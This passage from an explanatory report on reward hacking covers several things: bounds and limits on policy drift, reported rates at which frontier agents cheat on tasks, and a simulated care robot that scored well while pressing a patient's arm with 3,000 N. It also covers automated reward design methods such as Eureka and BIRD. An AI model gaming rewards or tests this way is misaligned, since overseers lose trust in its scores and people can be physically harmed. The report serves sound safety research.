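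They then prove a lower bound on the true return of any new policy that stays within situations and actions the base policy at least occasionally produces:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. r is the correlation between the two rewards. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved into situations and actions that are rare under the base policy. For each combination of situation and action, the new policy's share of time is divided by the base policy's share. χ² is the average of these ratios, weighted by the new policy's share of time in each combination, minus 1.

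Two invented policies illustrate the bound when r = 0.8. The first doubles the time it spends in some ordinary situation, from 10% to 20%. Its χ² is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.89 − 1 = 0.11, so the amount subtracted from the proxy gain is 0.6 × √0.11 = 0.2. If its proxy gain is 0.3, its true gain is at least 0.125. The second policy spends 10% of its time stopped on the ramp, 1,000 times the 0.01% that human drivers spend there. Its χ² is about 100, and the amount subtracted is about 6. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if mean speed rises by more than about six standard deviations.

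Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise

proxy return − λ × √χ²

where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward multiplied by √(1 − r²). The better the correlation, the further the policy may move away from the base policy. Nobody can calculate χ² directly in a large simulation, so a second network learns to tell the new policy's situations from the base policy's. The more confident it is that a situation comes from the new policy, the more the algorithm subtracts from the reward.

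Designers more often limit how far the new policy's actions differ from the base policy's in each situation, which is standard practice when training language models on human preferences. This limit is easier to compute, but small differences can add up over a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

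They reused three of Pan and colleagues' environments. In the insulin task they reversed the rewards, making health the true objective and using a proxy that prioritised saving on insulin. Skalse and colleagues' definition is symmetric, so swapping the true and proxy rewards doesn't change whether the pair is hackable. The table gives the median true return of five training runs, in thousands for the merge and insulin tasks. Values closer to zero are better.

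| Policy | Merge | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In all three cases, training on the proxy did far worse than the base policy without a limit and better than it with the full limit. For the merge and insulin, training with the full limit achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but for the pandemic it achieved only 11%. Perhaps good pandemic policies are very different from the base policy, so a method that stays close to it can't reach them.

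The results support the argument that small differences add up, more strongly for insulin than for the merge. For insulin, limiting only the actions did not help, while the full limit helped a great deal. At the merge, the two limits performed similarly, and limiting the situations but not the actions barely beat the base policy, at −2.18.

The method also worked in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy gives the robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered to it. Without a limit, the robot's true return was 2.35, less than half the base policy's 5.86. With the full limit, the true return was 9.17.

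All these figures are for the best λ for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by training with several values and measuring the true reward. A designer who has only a proxy can't choose λ this way. The formula for λ gives a starting point, but it requires the correlation r, and estimating r takes some measurements of the true reward. In their tests, the full limit did well over a wider range of λ than the limit on actions, so a rough estimate may be enough.

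### Capability and cheating in 2026

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, more capable agents often did more hacking, but each comparison kept the flawed reward the same. Developers of language-model agents, which carry out computer tasks for a user, can change the training as well as the model, and greater capability no longer reliably means more hacking among these agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). At Grok 4.7's launch in September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, so Astra is the stronger agent of the two,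 yet it cheats much less. The gap is far larger than the margins of error, though these are wide. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests, although every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. These findings are consistent with the merge experiment, since a more capable agent is still better at finding whatever flaws remain in its reward. AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because stronger models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

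## Care robots with rewards written by language models

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching an itch on a patient's arm, although at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg, when the task calls for 3 newtons. A language model had written the reward function used to train the robot. The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing methods that automate reward design in this way.

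The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard an industrial robot may press on a person working beside it. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives the limits for a trapped arm as 150 N on the upper arm and 160 N on the lower arm. The limits are twice as high for a brief bump in free space. The care robot's force of 3 kN was about 20 times the limit for trapping and 10 times the limit for a bump. The specification also limits the pressure on a trapped arm to about 190 N per square centimetre. To stay within that limit at 3 kN, the robot would have to spread the force evenly across 16 square centimetres, a large area for a scratching tool.

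These limits apply only roughly to care robots. The German guide covers only industrial robots, and patients may be frailer than factory workers. The force limits are meant to prevent even minor injuries, so they don't indicate how much damage 20 times the force would do. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the limits for blunt contact are also preliminary, because they were estimated from older literature.

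The simulation may exaggerate the peak force. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) builds the care environment from rigid shapes because soft bodies would have slowed it down too much. Stopping a 3 kg mass moving at 1 m/s takes an average force of 3,000 N over one millisecond, but only 150 N if soft tissue stretches the stop to 20 milliseconds. The same movement might therefore have done less harm to a real arm.

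### Why so much force cost so little

Assistax comes with its own reward for the scratching task, which BIRD calls the reference reward. BIRD hides it from the language model and uses it to grade the trained robots. By the published formula, it is

reward = exp(−distance² / 0.1) + 4 × S × F

The first part is 1 when the tool is at the itch and still 0.9 when it is 10 cm away. The second part applies only within 10 cm. S and F both have the form x × e^(−x), where x is the tool's speed divided by 0.1 m/s for S, and the contact force divided by 3 N for F. This expression peaks at x = 1 and falls toward zero on either side. If the tool is at the itch and moving at the right speed, the reward per step is:

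| Contact force | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0 N (no contact) | 1.00 |
| 3 N | 1.54 |
| 10 N | 1.17 |
| 30 N | 1.00 |
| 150 N | 1.00 |
| 3,000 N | 1.00 |

No amount of force makes the reward negative. Pressing with 3 kN scores the same as hovering beside the itch without touching the patient, which earns 65% of the maximum. In a 1,000-step episode, a single step at 3 kN loses at most 0.54 points out of about 1,540. BIRD also lists a control cost, but this normally depends on the motor commands rather than on what the robot hits.

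In Assistax, the simulated patient is a second agent that can move its arm to help. Hinckeldey and colleagues give it the same reward as the robot, so it has no incentive to pull away from a painful grip.

Assistax has an optional reward for meeting the patient's preferences, which by default include a force between 1.5 and 3.5 N. The scratching robot scored poorly on it. One bad step could hardly have caused that, so the robot probably pressed too hard, or moved at the wrong speed, for much of the episode. But this reward also cannot fall below zero. At 5 N the force part has fallen to 4% of its maximum, so it barely distinguishes 5 N from 3 kN. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), the older simulator that inspired Assistax, included the patient's preferences in its reward from the start.

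The robot got a good grade because the reference reward used for grading didn't deter such force. The robot was trained on the reward the language model wrote, which evidently didn't deter it either.

### Eight rewards for one button

Automatic reward design imitates how engineers design rewards by hand. A language model reads a description of the task, usually with the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate reward functions as short programs. The system discards programs that don't run and trains a policy with each of the others. It then scores the policies, keeps the best reward function and gives the language model feedback on it. The language model uses this feedback to write a new batch, and the cycle typically repeats about five times.

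*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of reward design for a robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, which all passed the check. The system then trained a policy with each reward for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never pressed it. The system kept the best reward and told the language model how the values of its parts, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The language model used this information to revise the reward.

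All eight programs ran without errors, so the check did not detect that one would fail completely. This only became clear after the system trained the policies. The method therefore takes a lot of computation, and its results depend on how the system scores a trained policy.

### Eureka

The button example uses Eureka, the method that made this loop popular. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 16 rewards per round for five rounds and ran the whole search five times, for up to 400 rewards per task. They tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including pairs of robot hands.

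Eureka's rewards beat those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The designers had one advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards. However, Eureka selected its rewards using the same measure used in the final comparison, which worked in its favour.

The feedback improved the results. On a subset of nine tasks, the average score fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the overall score and not the separate parts of the reward. GPT-4 also did worse when it wrote 32 rewards at once than when it wrote 16, received feedback and wrote 16 more.

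People can also give feedback. Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words what was wrong with the way a simulated humanoid ran, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. A large majority of 20 outside viewers preferred the result to Eureka's fully automatic version. The humanoid ran a little more slowly, but its gait was steadier and looked safer, qualities the score had not measured.

### Score or video

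BIRD sorts these methods by what they use to rank the candidates. Supervised methods, including Eureka, use a score from the benchmark. For the care tasks, that score was the reference reward, which did not account for force. Unsupervised methods never use the benchmark's score and usually have an AI model judge images of the robot instead.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, argue for judging a robot's behaviour by video. They told a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package, which counts as success if the score only records where the package ends up. Their own method, RDA, splits the instruction into steps such as "stand behind the package". A vision-language model watches the robot and rates each step from 0 to 1, with a reason.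 RDA uses the ratings to select the best reward and the reasons to guide the next revision. The robot trained this way pushed the package as asked.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions better than Eureka and succeeded about as often. However, Lee and colleagues used a second vision-language model to rate how well the robot in each video followed instructions, so the test can't reveal errors that both models miss. For example, both could miss too much force on a patient's arm, which is harder to see than a thrown package.

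BIRD's version of RDA gives the judge 20 evenly spaced images from each 1,000-step episode. A force peak that lasts one step has a 2% chance of coinciding with one of them, and even then the image would show only that a tool was touching an arm, not how much force it applied. The image-based driving rewards had a similar problem detecting speed.

### Six methods and thirty choices

The many published methods are hard to compare because each team used its own tasks, language model and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of them on the same 21 tasks, which range from pressing buttons and opening drawers to feeding a patient and making a humanoid walk. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except for one method that trained four.

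REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards instead of only the current best one, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another, and the low-budget method was closer to the others than its budget would suggest. RDA, the only one of the six methods that relied on an image judge, gave uneven results on the care and humanoid tasks.

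The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the saved version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward, rather than the last version
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- ranking candidates by whether the policy completed the task
- showing the language model its last four exchanges

Most of the others, including many of the researchers' own ideas, made little difference. With 30 comparisons at the usual 95% level, one or two would look clear by chance even if nothing worked, so some of the four clear results may be due to chance. None of the nine tasks in this experiment involved a patient or a humanoid. The results are useful for raising scores on simple tasks, but they don't show how to keep a care robot gentle.

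Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, which came first and second over all 21 tasks. Neither these nor the older methods reliably produced robots that did the care and humanoid tasks both successfully and naturally.

### Two people watching 257 clips

Two people rated video clips of the trained robots to find out what the benchmark's scores meant. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, in most cases, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they would have expected. The table compares their ratings of task completion with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores rank the clips in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

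| Tasks | Clips | Mean score | Mean human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple movement (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Care (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoids (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two correlations are low for opposite reasons. On the care tasks, the raters were too generous. They saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place. On the humanoid tasks, the raters could see that the robot wasn't walking, but the reward function still rewarded what it did. Low agreement is therefore a warning, but someone still has to work out whether the score or the raters are wrong.

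This is a small study. Both raters were authors of the paper, so they knew its purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on whether the robot had completed a task (0.83) but less on whether it looked natural (0.54). These figures come from only 24 and 17 clips, respectively, that both had rated. The margin of error for the care tasks runs from 0 to 0.76, which overlaps with the margin for simple manipulation.

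The researchers also compared Claude Opus 5, their image judge, with the human raters. Its ratings were about as close to the benchmark's scores as theirs for low-scoring policies, but for high-scoring policies its average error was about 0.42, while theirs stayed near 0.23. If that is right, the judge gets worse at picking the best reward as the rewards improve. But the comparison treats the benchmark's score as the truth, so if a flailing humanoid has a high score, it counts a judge's low rating as an error.

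One remedy is to give the judge measurements as well as images, and ERA-U already does some of this. For a care robot, the measurements would have to include the highest force in the episode, since readings taken only at the moments of the 20 images would usually miss a short peak.

### Walking without walking

Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots moved forward while flailing their limbs.

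Learning algorithms often find odd solutions, so the researchers checked whether the training was at fault by writing two movements by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both received about as much reward as the learned policies. The walking reward multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps, so a designer who wants a normal gait has to specify it in the reward.

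An unnatural gait isn't necessarily dangerous, but a robot with flailing arms could easily hit someone in a home or hospital. The reward has no term for hitting people because the simulation contains no people.

### Thirty people and a thirsty agent

People also make mistakes when they design rewards. Knox and colleagues had found driving teams tuning rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of tuning in an experiment with 30 participants from four US universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth.

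The task was far simpler than scratching an itch. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose these numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings.

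Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked. Nevertheless, 97% of participants added something to guide the agent, and 53% ended up with a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one arrangement of food and water. One gave the following reasons and numbers:

| State | Reward | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1.0 | the best state |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | better than being thirsty |
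| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | |
| Both | −1.0 | the worst state |

The best policy under this sensible-looking reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, whereas a trip to the food usually ends with the agent walking back thirsty, at −1 per step. The participant had ranked the states from good to bad without adding up the rewards the agent would collect over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

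They also found that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward, meaning that it suited one learning algorithm at the expense of others. One participant tried a reward that kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode with a standard algorithm called DDQN, then dropped it for one that kept it fed for 0.2 steps with the same algorithm. However, the 68% depends on a lenient definition, which counted a reward as overfitted if any earlier attempt beat it by four steps per episode with any of three algorithms.

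A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained simple agents on 5,196 rewards, using discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward that works well with one discount factor may therefore work poorly with another, even in a grid world.

### Fewer mistakes or faster ones?

Automation should catch many of the mistakes that the participants made. They tried about four rewards each, while a BIRD search tries 40. An agent that drinks forever gets a very poor score, so the search would discard its reward however sensible the numbers looked. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka did better when it started from a human reward than from nothing, even if the human reward was poor. They suggest that people are better at knowing which quantities matter than at combining them. If so, a person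 could list the quantities and let the search set the weights.

The rewards probably still overfit to the learning algorithm. Eureka selects and tests its rewards with the same algorithm and settings, and BIRD uses one algorithm for each group of tasks. This does no harm to someone who only needs the trained robot, but it matters if another team reuses the reward with a different algorithm.

Mistakes that don't lower the score are the main problem, because a wider search is more likely to find them. Suppose one reward in 20 leads to a policy that scores slightly higher by handling the patient roughly. Someone who tries four rewards has a 19% chance of coming across one, and might notice the rough handling by watching the robot. An automated search that tries 40 has an 87% chance, and it will keep that reward because of the higher score.

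More rounds of revision don't seem to bring the rewards closer to the designers' own. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. On the simple manipulation tasks, the distance shrank significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and grew in ten. Rewards closer to the reference didn't produce better scores, so this isn't bad in itself. But a rising score is no evidence that the language model's rewards are getting closer to what the designers intended.

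Lee and colleagues mention a successor to Eureka in which prompts about safety made the rewards harder to exploit. People's comments also help, as they did with the rewards for Gran Turismo. Once somebody has written a safety check, the loop can apply it with little extra effort. For example, the program could run the crash-or-parked comparison on every driving reward, or reject any care robot that ever presses with more than 150 N. The simulator already measures the contact force at every step, so the second check would have rejected the scratching robot.
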